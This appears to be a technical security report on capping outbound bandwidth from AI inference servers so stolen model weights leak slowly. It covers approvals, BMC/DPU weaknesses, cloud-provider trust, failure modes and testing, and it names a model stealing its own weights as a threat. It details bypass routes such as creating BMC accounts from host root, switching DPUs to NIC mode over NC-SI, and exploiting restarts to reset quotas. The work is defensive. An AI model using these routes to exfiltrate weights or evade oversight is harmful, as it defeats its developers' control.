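|---|---|---|
| Two-party control (Anthropic) | Weights and "other sensitive resources" | Treating the cap's settings as a sensitive resource |
| Extra reviews and signed changes (Anthropic) | Code for security infrastructure, among other things | Keeping the cap's settings in a protected repository |
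| Hourly login (Anthropic) | Privileged cloud accounts | Applying the rule to the enforcer's accounts too |
| Dual authorization (Thiergart and colleagues) | Commands the organisation chooses, especially those involving protected models and their keys | Adding changes to the cap to the list |
| Signed firmware (Thiergart and colleagues) | AI accelerators inside a Weight Enclave | Extending the rule to switches and DPUs |

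Anthropic may already apply some of these measures to its egress limits, since the limits are part of its security infrastructure. It has not published a rule requiring two people to approve a higher limit, and it redacted some details of its two-party controls.

Two approvals give less protection if one break-in can produce both. This can happen if the same software manages both approvers' laptops, or if an administrator can create a second account and use it to approve their own request. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two approvers for operations on weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who approve changes, so that two dishonest approvers cannot count on being paired.

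AI code review raises a similar problem. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If the threat model includes a model trying to steal its own weights, a copy of that model should not count as one of the two approvers.

#### Where the device checks the approval

Many approval systems check for two approvals in the code repository, but the switch accepts any valid command from the automation system's account. An intruder with that account's password can bypass the two-person rule by sending commands directly to the switch.

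The SL5 draft suggests enforcing dual authorization through approval software or through cryptography that splits a secret between people. With a split secret, neither person can authorise the change alone, even by breaking into the approval software. Ordinary switches do not support this for individual settings, so the operator could put a small separate machine in front of the enforcer and give only that machine the administrator's password. A change would work as follows:

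1. The engineer writes down the exact change, including the device, the new limit, a serial number and an expiry date.
2. Two people check it on separate computers and sign it with their own hardware keys.
3. The small machine verifies both signatures and rejects any serial number that it has seen before.
4. It sends the command to the enforcer and reads the limit back.
5. It sends a record to a log that neither the engineer nor the GPU servers' administrators can edit.

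The serial number prevents an intruder from reusing an old approval for a higher limit. The small machine becomes a valuable target, but it needs far less software than a full automation system. The operator also has to close every other way of logging in to the enforcer, except a tightly controlled route for emergencies.

Firmware needs a signature check as well, because new firmware can ignore the approved settings. The SL5 draft calls for AI accelerators to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host. The same check would help on a DPU or a switch. An attacker might still install an old signed version with a known flaw, so the device also needs to refuse downgrades.

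Someone has to enter the room to change a fixed-speed link. The SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that hold protected systems.

#### Waiting before a cap can rise

An operator can also delay every increase in the cap, much as a time lock keeps a bank vault closed even when a robber forces an employee to enter the code. Decreases should take effect immediately, because defenders may need to lower the cap during a theft.

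The waiting period gives staff time to notice and cancel an increase that an intruder got approved. Suppose the intruder requests full link speed on the 72-GPU node and immediately starts copying DeepSeek-R1 under the old cap. With a one-day wait, the node sends 124 gigabytes on the first day. If nobody cancels the increase, it then sends the remaining 547 gigabytes in about 11 seconds, and the theft takes just over a day instead of 5.4 days. The wait therefore has to be longer than staff need to react, including at weekends.

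Limiting the size of each increase helps when the original cap is low. Under a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, copying the model takes 78 days. If the intruder can raise the cap to full speed after a week, the theft takes a week. If the cap can only double once a week, the theft takes about 25 days, and the intruder has to get three separate increases past the staff. The SL5 draft's rule on output caps mentions neither safeguard but is compatible with both.

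### The BMC between the host and the enforcer

A BMC is dangerous to a cap because it has connections to the host, the network card and the management network. Designs vary, but a GPU server's BMC often has several of these interfaces:

- A local command channel, usually for the IPMI management protocol, lets the host read sensors and change BMC settings. On many servers, root on the host can use it to create a BMC administrator account without knowing any BMC password.
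- A virtual network connection inside the server gives the host access to Redfish, a newer management interface that works like a web service.
- Hardware connections for the remote screen, storage and firmware let the BMC act on the host, and on some older chips they also let the host reach the BMC's memory.
- NC-SI, a link between the BMC and the network card, lets the BMC manage the card and sometimes send its own traffic through the card's port.

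An intruder may be able to use the first and last of these interfaces to reach the DPU from the host without going through the network. With root on the host, the intruder creates an account on the server's BMC, then uses the BMC to send the DPU a command over NC-SI. That command can switch a BlueField to NIC mode, which removes the cap, and NVIDIA does not promise that zero-trust mode will block it.

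The operator can reduce this risk by disabling the host's access to the BMC wherever the server allows it, and by setting alerts for new BMC accounts and DPU restarts. An attacker who controls the BMC can use it to attack a top-of-rack switch only through the management network.

#### Flaws in BMC software

Even if the operator closes these routes, a flaw in the BMC may open one again. Recent cases fall into a few classes.

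Some flaws let an attacker bypass the login. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed one in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that many server makers use. An attacker who could reach Redfish, over the network or from the host, could take full control of the BMC. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of ten. In June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

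Other flaws let an attacker keep access to the BMC. In January 2025, Supermicro, a large server maker, fixed a fault in how its BMCs check firmware. In September, the security company Binarly reported that attackers could get around the fix. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could install altered firmware, which would remain after staff wiped the server's drives and reinstalled its operating system.

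A third class breaks the barrier between the host and the BMC in the chip itself. CVE-2019-6260, a flaw in widely used ASPEED BMC chips, let software on the host read and change the BMC's memory. Although the flaw is old, it shows that running its own operating system does not by itself protect a BMC from root on the host.

Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* summarises the agencies' advice to install patches, strengthen credentials, restrict network access and regularly check the firmware for unexpected changes. The agencies also tell operators to assume that an unused BMC may one day be activated, because staff can connect a forgotten port by accident. These measures make a break-in less likely but cannot rule out an unknown flaw, so the enforcer should not trust commands from a GPU server's BMC.

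### One orchestrator for many DPUs

Operators of large DPU fleets use an orchestrator, software that installs the DPUs' operating systems, starts their services and sends them their settings. It can correct a DPU whose settings have drifted from the approved ones, but an intruder who controls the orchestrator may be able to lift every cap in the fleet.

NVIDIA's orchestrator for BlueField cards is the DOCA Platform Framework (DPF). NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026) explains how to use it when the host is untrusted:

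1. The operator gives DPF a range of network addresses, where it looks for the DPUs' own BMCs.
2. DPF logs in to each BMC through Redfish and installs an operating system on the DPU.
3. The DPUs join a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that the orchestrator can manage together.
4. DPF starts network services in containers on the DPUs' Arm cores and connects the host's traffic to them.

An output cap could reach the DPUs by the same route. All management traffic uses the out-of-band network, so an intruder with root on a GPU server has no direct connection to DPF.

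NVIDIA requires the same root password on the BMC of every DPU that DPF manages, and administrators following the guide store it in a settings file on the jump node, the machine they use to reach the rest of the system. Anyone with this password and access to the management network can log in to all these BMCs and may be able to turn off zero-trust mode from there.

The example network also does not isolate the devices from one another, because the management switch puts the DPUs' BMCs, the DPUs' operating systems and the Kubernetes machines on one network. Following CISA's advice against management connections between devices would require extra rules. On each DPU, the BMC and the operating system also share a single one-gigabit management cable, so unplugging it disconnects both.

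One physical machine in the example runs the firewall, the jump node, the server-provisioning system and all three machines that control the Kubernetes cluster, each as a separate virtual machine. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor gets them all. The firewall connects to the management network, the high-speed network and the outside, and gives the management network access to the internet. NVIDIA presents this as one "opinionated" example with just two worker servers. A large operator would spread these functions over more machines but would still need to protect each function.

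An operator can limit the damage by dividing the fleet. If a thousand DPUs are split evenly among 20 DPF installations with different passwords and administrators, one stolen password gives access to only 50. The operator can also download NVIDIA's software, check it, and then serve it from a local machine, so that the management network needs no internet connection. The orchestrator for the DPUs should not share a cluster or administrators with the one that runs the inference software, because someone who controls the host could then also control its enforcer.

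A switch or fixed-speed link outside DPF's control would still slow a theft after an intruder had taken over DPF.

### When a cloud provider holds the controls

A developer that rents servers often has no access to the switches, DPUs or BMCs. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A developer in this position has to secure its caps through several companies, each with its own management systems.

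This division of control protects the cap even if an intruder takes over the developer's accounts as well as its servers. The protection is lost if the provider offers the cap as a setting in the developer's cloud account, because an account administrator can then change it. The developer should therefore ask the provider for a cap that the developer's own accounts cannot raise, and can set a lower limit for everyday use.

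In return, the developer has to trust the provider's staff and defences. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises protection against corporate spies. The post argues that this includes spies at the hosting companies and that Anthropic probably could not stop them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that a May 2025 change to the policy had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic counts the providers' executives as such insiders.

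That dispute is about what Anthropic promised. Whatever the answer, an administrator at the provider who can both change the cap and access the servers could bypass the cap, so the developer needs some assurance about how the provider limits that person's power. It can seek this through contracts, audits and attestation.

A developer's contract with a provider can require particular safeguards. Anthropic requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review, role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for model deployments. The published list does not mention egress limits. A contract for an output cap should also state who at the provider can raise the cap, how many people must approve the change, how long they must wait before making it and how soon the provider must tell the developer.

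An audit can check whether the provider follows these rules, but it usually covers a sample of the controls over a limited period. Public scrutiny of cloud companies has also weakened in the United States, where the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, ceased to exist in early 2025, according to *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026). The board had investigated the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins to many customers' accounts. The break-in is a warning for output caps too, because a single provider key defeated the separation between customers.

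As with a host, attestation can show that a DPU started with approved firmware but not that the rate limit is still in force. An attestation report would be more useful if it included the current limit and the time of its last change, signed with a key that the provider's administrators cannot use. The developer can also test the limit by sending harmless data faster than it allows and measuring how much arrives.

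Amazon offers a stronger technical assurance for customers' data. It says its Nitro System gives Amazon staff no way to log in to a customer's server or read its memory, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim when it reviewed the design in 2023. But Amazon still configures the network around the server, so the claim does not show who could raise an output cap enforced in that network.

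The safest arrangement gives each company a veto. The provider raises the ceiling only after two of the developer's staff sign a request and two of the provider's own staff approve it. An intruder has to deceive or break into both companies, unless the provider's engineers can bypass the procedure. The developer could reduce that risk by installing its own limiter in series with the provider's, although the provider's staff would still have physical access to it.

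Developers that build their own data centres take on more of this work. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data centre physical security and platform security because it was building data centres and running more of its software on bare metal. It will need fewer promises from cloud providers at those sites, but its own staff will control more of the servers, BMCs and network equipment. Anthropic will therefore have to create internally the separation that a cloud contract creates between customer and provider.

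## How enforcers fail and how to test them

An enforcer can stop limiting traffic even if nobody has attacked it. It may crash, restart, or lose contact with the system that configures it. Traffic then continues without a limit if the enforcer fails open, or stops if it fails closed.

Failing closed protects the weights, which a thief could otherwise copy in 13 seconds over a 400-gigabit connection, but it also cuts off customers. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day, so an hour's outage would cost about $4,200. An attacker who can crash a fail-closed enforcer can shut down the service at will. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 systems to stay available as well as secret, and they list backup arrangements for fail-closed encryption devices among their open questions.

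If the link is slow, the enforcer can fail open and keep customers connected while staff make repairs, because the link still limits how fast a thief can copy the weights.

### Default behaviour

Open vSwitch, the virtual switch supplied with BlueField DPUs, often gets its forwarding rules from a separate program called a controller. Its manual, quoted in *Kolla Ansible*, OpenStack's tool for installing private clouds, describes two modes for when the controller stops responding. In "standalone" mode, the default, Open vSwitch waits three times its usual checking interval and then forwards traffic like an ordinary switch. In "secure" mode, it creates no rules of its own and keeps trying to reach the controller.

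If the cap is one of the controller's rules, Open vSwitch's standalone mode makes it fail open. The Launchpad bug report *Missing secure fail mode on physical bridges* quotes a log in which Open vSwitch could not reach its controller for 15 seconds and reported that it was "failing open". It then cleared the existing rules, which would have included any cap. Failing open did not keep the network running normally either, because clearing the rules disrupted traffic.

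Red Hat tried secure mode in its version of OpenStack. Karis (2016) reported a complete loss of connectivity after a control server restarted, and traced it to the change to secure mode. Coufal (2016), in *Compute and controller nodes are not reachable after reboot*, recorded a similar fault. Six weeks after that report, Red Hat released a fix that made standalone the default, so that traffic could flow before any controlling program had started.

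Other developers have chosen secure mode instead. Fernandes (2021) proposed a change in *ovn-controller* that ensures secure mode on one type of virtual switch, because standalone mode could flood the network with duplicate packets after a restart. Pica8, which makes switch software, uses secure mode by default. An operator therefore has to set the mode explicitly and test it.

A device can also keep enforcing the last limit it received. NVIDIA's *DPU Configuration* describes this approach in NVIDIA Infra Controller, which manages bare-metal servers. If a DPU loses contact with the controller, it keeps its last known configuration, but if the controller replies that it does not recognise the DPU, the DPU isolates itself and its host. Keeping the last configuration suits an output cap well because the limit and the service both stay in place during a brief fault. But defenders cannot lower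 the cap on a DPU that is out of contact, so they need another way to cut it off, such as closing its switch port.

### Seven ways to lose a cap

| Failure | Typical cause | Effect on the cap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device restart | An update, crash or power cut | Traffic may flow before the device reloads the cap | Load the cap before enabling traffic |
| Lost counter | The device keeps its count only in temporary memory | A quota starts again from zero | Save the count where it survives a restart |
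| Failover to an unmetered path | A cable or device fails and traffic moves to a backup | The backup has no limit, or has a second allowance | Put the limit where both paths meet, or share one count |
| A rule that misses some traffic | The rule covers only one protocol or port | Other traffic leaves uncounted | Block everything that the rule does not cover |
| Unit error | Someone enters megabits as megabytes | The cap is eight times too high | Write the unit beside every number and measure the real rate |
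| Configuration drift | A reinstallation, manual repair or missed update | The device enforces an old limit or none | Compare live settings with the approved ones |
| Emergency override left in place | Staff raise the cap during an outage and forget to lower it | The cap stays too high | Make every override expire automatically |

#### Lost counters

If a device with a daily quota Q restarts n times, the restarts divide the day into n + 1 periods. If the count returns to zero each time, the device can allow up to Q in every period:

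bytes sent in a day ≤ (n + 1) × Q

The 72-GPU node in the worked example is allowed to send 124 gigabytes a day. Five restarts raise the limit to about 746 gigabytes, enough for all of DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA says that hard-resetting a BlueField takes up to two minutes, so if the quota were the only limit, a thief who could trigger resets might finish in about ten minutes.

A rate limit prevents this. At 1.44 megabytes per second, a restart gives the thief at most another full token bucket, which is usually a few megabytes or less. Switching to a spare device with its own count has the same effect as a restart, so the operator should limit the rate on the spare too.

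The device can also protect a quota by counting data as sent before sending it. For example, it can save a record that the next gigabyte has been used before releasing any of it. A restart then wastes up to a gigabyte of the customers' allowance but gives the thief no extra data.

It also helps to restrict who can restart the device. In ordinary DPU mode, the host can shut down a BlueField's Arm cores. NVIDIA notes that the host's shutdown commands do not apply in zero-trust mode, although a server's BMC may still be able to reset the card.

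#### BlueField's start-up

A restart can also leave a short period without any cap. NVIDIA describes how a BlueField in DPU mode starts:

1. The card blocks the host's access to the network.
2. The card's own driver loads and configures the network hardware. The host's driver can load only after this.
3. The virtual switch on the Arm cores loads its default rules.
4. The card automatically enables the host's traffic.

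The card therefore fails closed until step 4. A custom cap has to be in place before then, because the default rules in NVIDIA's *Virtual Switch on DPU* connect the host's port to the network port without one. If a script or remote controller adds the cap 14 seconds later, a thief has time to send the whole model.

This gap is most dangerous when the card restarts while the server keeps running. If both restart, the card will probably have loaded the cap before the server is ready to send anything. NVIDIA documents a command that resets the Arm cores but not the network chip. The operator should test whether the chip keeps enforcing the old cap while the cores restart.

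The simplest remedy is to put the cap in the rules that the virtual switch loads first. The operator can also leave the host's port out of the default rules and have a start-up program connect it only after reading the cap back from the hardware. Either change must be in the card's installation image, because NVIDIA's software recreates the default connections when the card first starts after a reinstallation.

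NVIDIA's *WaitingForNetworkConfig and DPU health* explains that Infra Controller does not move a server to its next stage until the DPU has recently reported that it is healthy and has the latest configuration. An operator could add a similar check at the top-of-rack switch, keeping the server's port closed until the DPU reports that the cap is active.

#### Missed traffic and unit errors

NVIDIA's instructions for the virtual switch show how easily a rule can miss traffic. NVIDIA describes one example as dropping all packets between two hardware addresses, but the command applies only to IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, so IPv6 packets between the same addresses would pass. Another example lets RDMA traffic skip the rules that track connections, because the card cannot track it. If an operator attached a cap only to tracked connections, RDMA traffic would not count towards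 the cap.

A single cap on all traffic from the host's port avoids both problems.

Operators can set the wrong limit because similar tools use different units. NVIDIA's *QoS Configuration* gives BlueField rate limits in megabytes per second, while an older version of the page uses megabits. If an operator who wants 12 megabits (1.5 megabytes) per second enters 12 megabytes, the time needed to copy DeepSeek-R1 falls from 5.2 days to less than 16 hours. On the newer page, the text also describes a limit of 2,000 megabytes per second, but the command beneath it sets 200.

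#### Drift

Devices in a fleet can end up with different settings when some miss an update or staff repair one by hand. To detect this, NVIDIA gives every DPU configuration a version number that rises with each change. The DPU reports the number it has applied, and Infra Controller shows a change as complete only after receiving this report. For the first 30 seconds after a change, the DPU also reports itself as unhealthy, which allows time for problems to appear.

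A matching version number is good evidence that the DPU received its settings. It does not prove that the hardware is limiting traffic, and an intruder who controlled the DPU could report any number. The operator still has to measure how much data gets through.

### Exceptions that expire

Some legitimate transfers need more bandwidth than a low cap allows. At 1.44 megabytes per second, an engineer copying DeepSeek-R1 to another site has to wait 5.4 days, the same time a thief would need. If the operator provides no approved way to make such transfers, staff will be tempted to turn the cap off.

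Loading a model also exceeds such caps, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest measuring total traffic over a longer period, allowing infrequent bursts, or sending the model through a trusted server that checks it first. They were trying to detect secret training, for which one large transfer matters little. A general allowance for bursts is dangerous when the goal is to prevent theft, because an allowance large enough to load the model is also large enough to send out a stolen copy.

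Only the machine that sends the weights needs an exception, which should be as narrow as possible. It can specify:

- the machine that may send the data and the machine that may receive it
- the number of bytes
- the start and end times

For example, at one gigabyte per second, the 671-gigabyte model takes about 11 minutes to copy. The operator could allow 680 gigabytes to a single address for 15 minutes and count them separately from customers' answers. The exception ends when either limit is reached. The receiving machine needs the same protection as the sender, because it will hold a full copy of the weights.

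When staff temporarily raise the output cap, the enforcer should end the exception itself. If staff instead schedule a second command to restore the old cap, that command may fail and leave the higher limit in place. The enforcer should time the exception with its own countdown, so that an intruder can't extend it by changing the network's clock. If the enforcer restarts, it should cancel all exceptions and make staff request new ones.

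Emergency overrides can work the same way, with the same two-person approval as other increases. If staff raise the node's cap fourfold for two hours to handle a rush of customers, the node can send at most 41 gigabytes, about half of the 84-gigabyte compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1. If the override never expired, a thief could copy the full uncompressed model in 32 hours.

### Enforcers in series

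If traffic has to pass through several enforcers, the lowest cap that still works sets the limit. Suppose a DPU limits a node to 1.44 megabytes per second, the switch limits it to 2, and a 100-megabit link can carry 12.5. While both caps work, a thief needs 5.4 days to copy DeepSeek-R1. If the DPU fails open, the theft takes 3.9 days, and if the switch fails open too, it takes 15 hours.

The benefit depends on whether the enforcers fail independently. If one is out of action 1% of the time and the other 2%, and their failures are unrelated, both are out of action only 0.02% of the time:

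0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

A shared weakness can remove most of this benefit. If a single fault, such as a bad update from a shared automation system, disables both enforcers 0.5% of the time, the total rises to about 0.52%, which is 26 times what it would be without that fault. A shared administrator password or a common manufacturer can have the same effect. The calculation also underestimates the risk from deliberate attacks, because an intruder who disables one enforcer will then try to get past the other.

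Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft applies this reasoning to encryption. It requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every network connection between facilities, following the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". If one supplier's firmware, hardware or key handling has a flaw, the other device should still work. The draft does not require two suppliers for output caps, but the same argument applies. NIST's text for this control warns that a greater variety of equipment is harder to manage and can lead to mistakes.

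Enforcers in series also hide each other's failures. While the DPU holds traffic to 1.44 megabytes per second, the switch never has to enforce its own limit of 2 megabytes per second, so nobody would notice if that limit disappeared. Testers therefore have to check each enforcer separately, using a server with no model weights on it when they lift the stricter cap.

### Testing a cap

A basic test imitates a thief with root but uses harmless data, so that a failed cap does not cause a real leak:

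1. Testers set up a server with the same hardware, cables and settings as the inference servers but without any weights.
2. They create a file of random data, for example ten gigabytes. Random data does not compress, so its size stays the same on the way out.
3. Using root, they remove every limit on the host and send the file as fast as they can to a receiver outside the boundary.
4. The receiver records when each packet arrives and how large it is.
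5. The testers check that no period of t seconds contains more than r·t + b bytes, the most that the token bucket should allow.

At 1.44 megabytes per second, the file should take about 1.9 hours to arrive. Testers then repeat the transfer through every network port in the inventory, and with IPv4, IPv6, RDMA, multicast and many simultaneous connections. They should also send data from several servers at once to check any shared budget.

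Testers compare the counts from the host, the enforcer and the receiver. The host's count may be higher than the receiver's because the enforcer drops packets. If the receiver's count is noticeably higher than the enforcer's count of data passed, either some data took an unmetered path or the enforcer's counter is wrong.

#### Restarts under load

A cap that works in steady conditions may still fail during a restart. While the test server sends at full speed, staff should restart the DPU's Arm cores, the whole card, the switch and the gateway, one at a time. They should also disconnect the controller and unplug a cable to trigger any failover. For each event, the receiver's record shows whether traffic stopped, stayed within the cap or briefly exceeded it.

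The record has to be precise, because an uncapped 400-gigabit link can release 50 gigabytes in one second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that someone could time a forbidden workload to run between their monitor's 15-second samples.

#### Unauthorized changes

Testers should also try to lift the cap without permission. They can try to change the DPU's mode, install firmware on it and log in to the enforcer, all from the host. They can also use an ordinary administrator's account to request a higher limit with only one approval or to try to reuse an expired exception. Every attempt should fail and raise an alarm. The testers should time the staff's response and compare it with the delay the cap provides.

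#### How often to test

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests, but Thiergart and colleagues leave their frequency to each organisation.

Frequent tests are especially valuable for enforcers in series. Suppose each of two enforcers fails silently about once a year, at unrelated times, and only a test reveals the failure. With monthly tests, a failure lasts about 15 days on average, so each enforcer is broken 4% of the time and both are broken for about 15 hours a year. With weekly tests, each is broken about 1% of the time and both are broken for about 48 minutes a year. Operators should also repeat the tests after a firmware update, a cabling change or a reinstallation, since these can remove a cap.

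#### Published results

No one has published results of such tests for output caps on inference servers. Anthropic has described its egress controls but has not released measurements of how they perform during a restart or against a tester with root access.

The nearest published test is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, which did not enforce a cap. They write that their report "barely touches on security" and recommend repeating the work on hardware closer to a real data centre's and having testers attack the monitor. Amodo Design's DPU prototype does limit bandwidth, but it is meant to verify how companies use AI chips, not to prevent theft.
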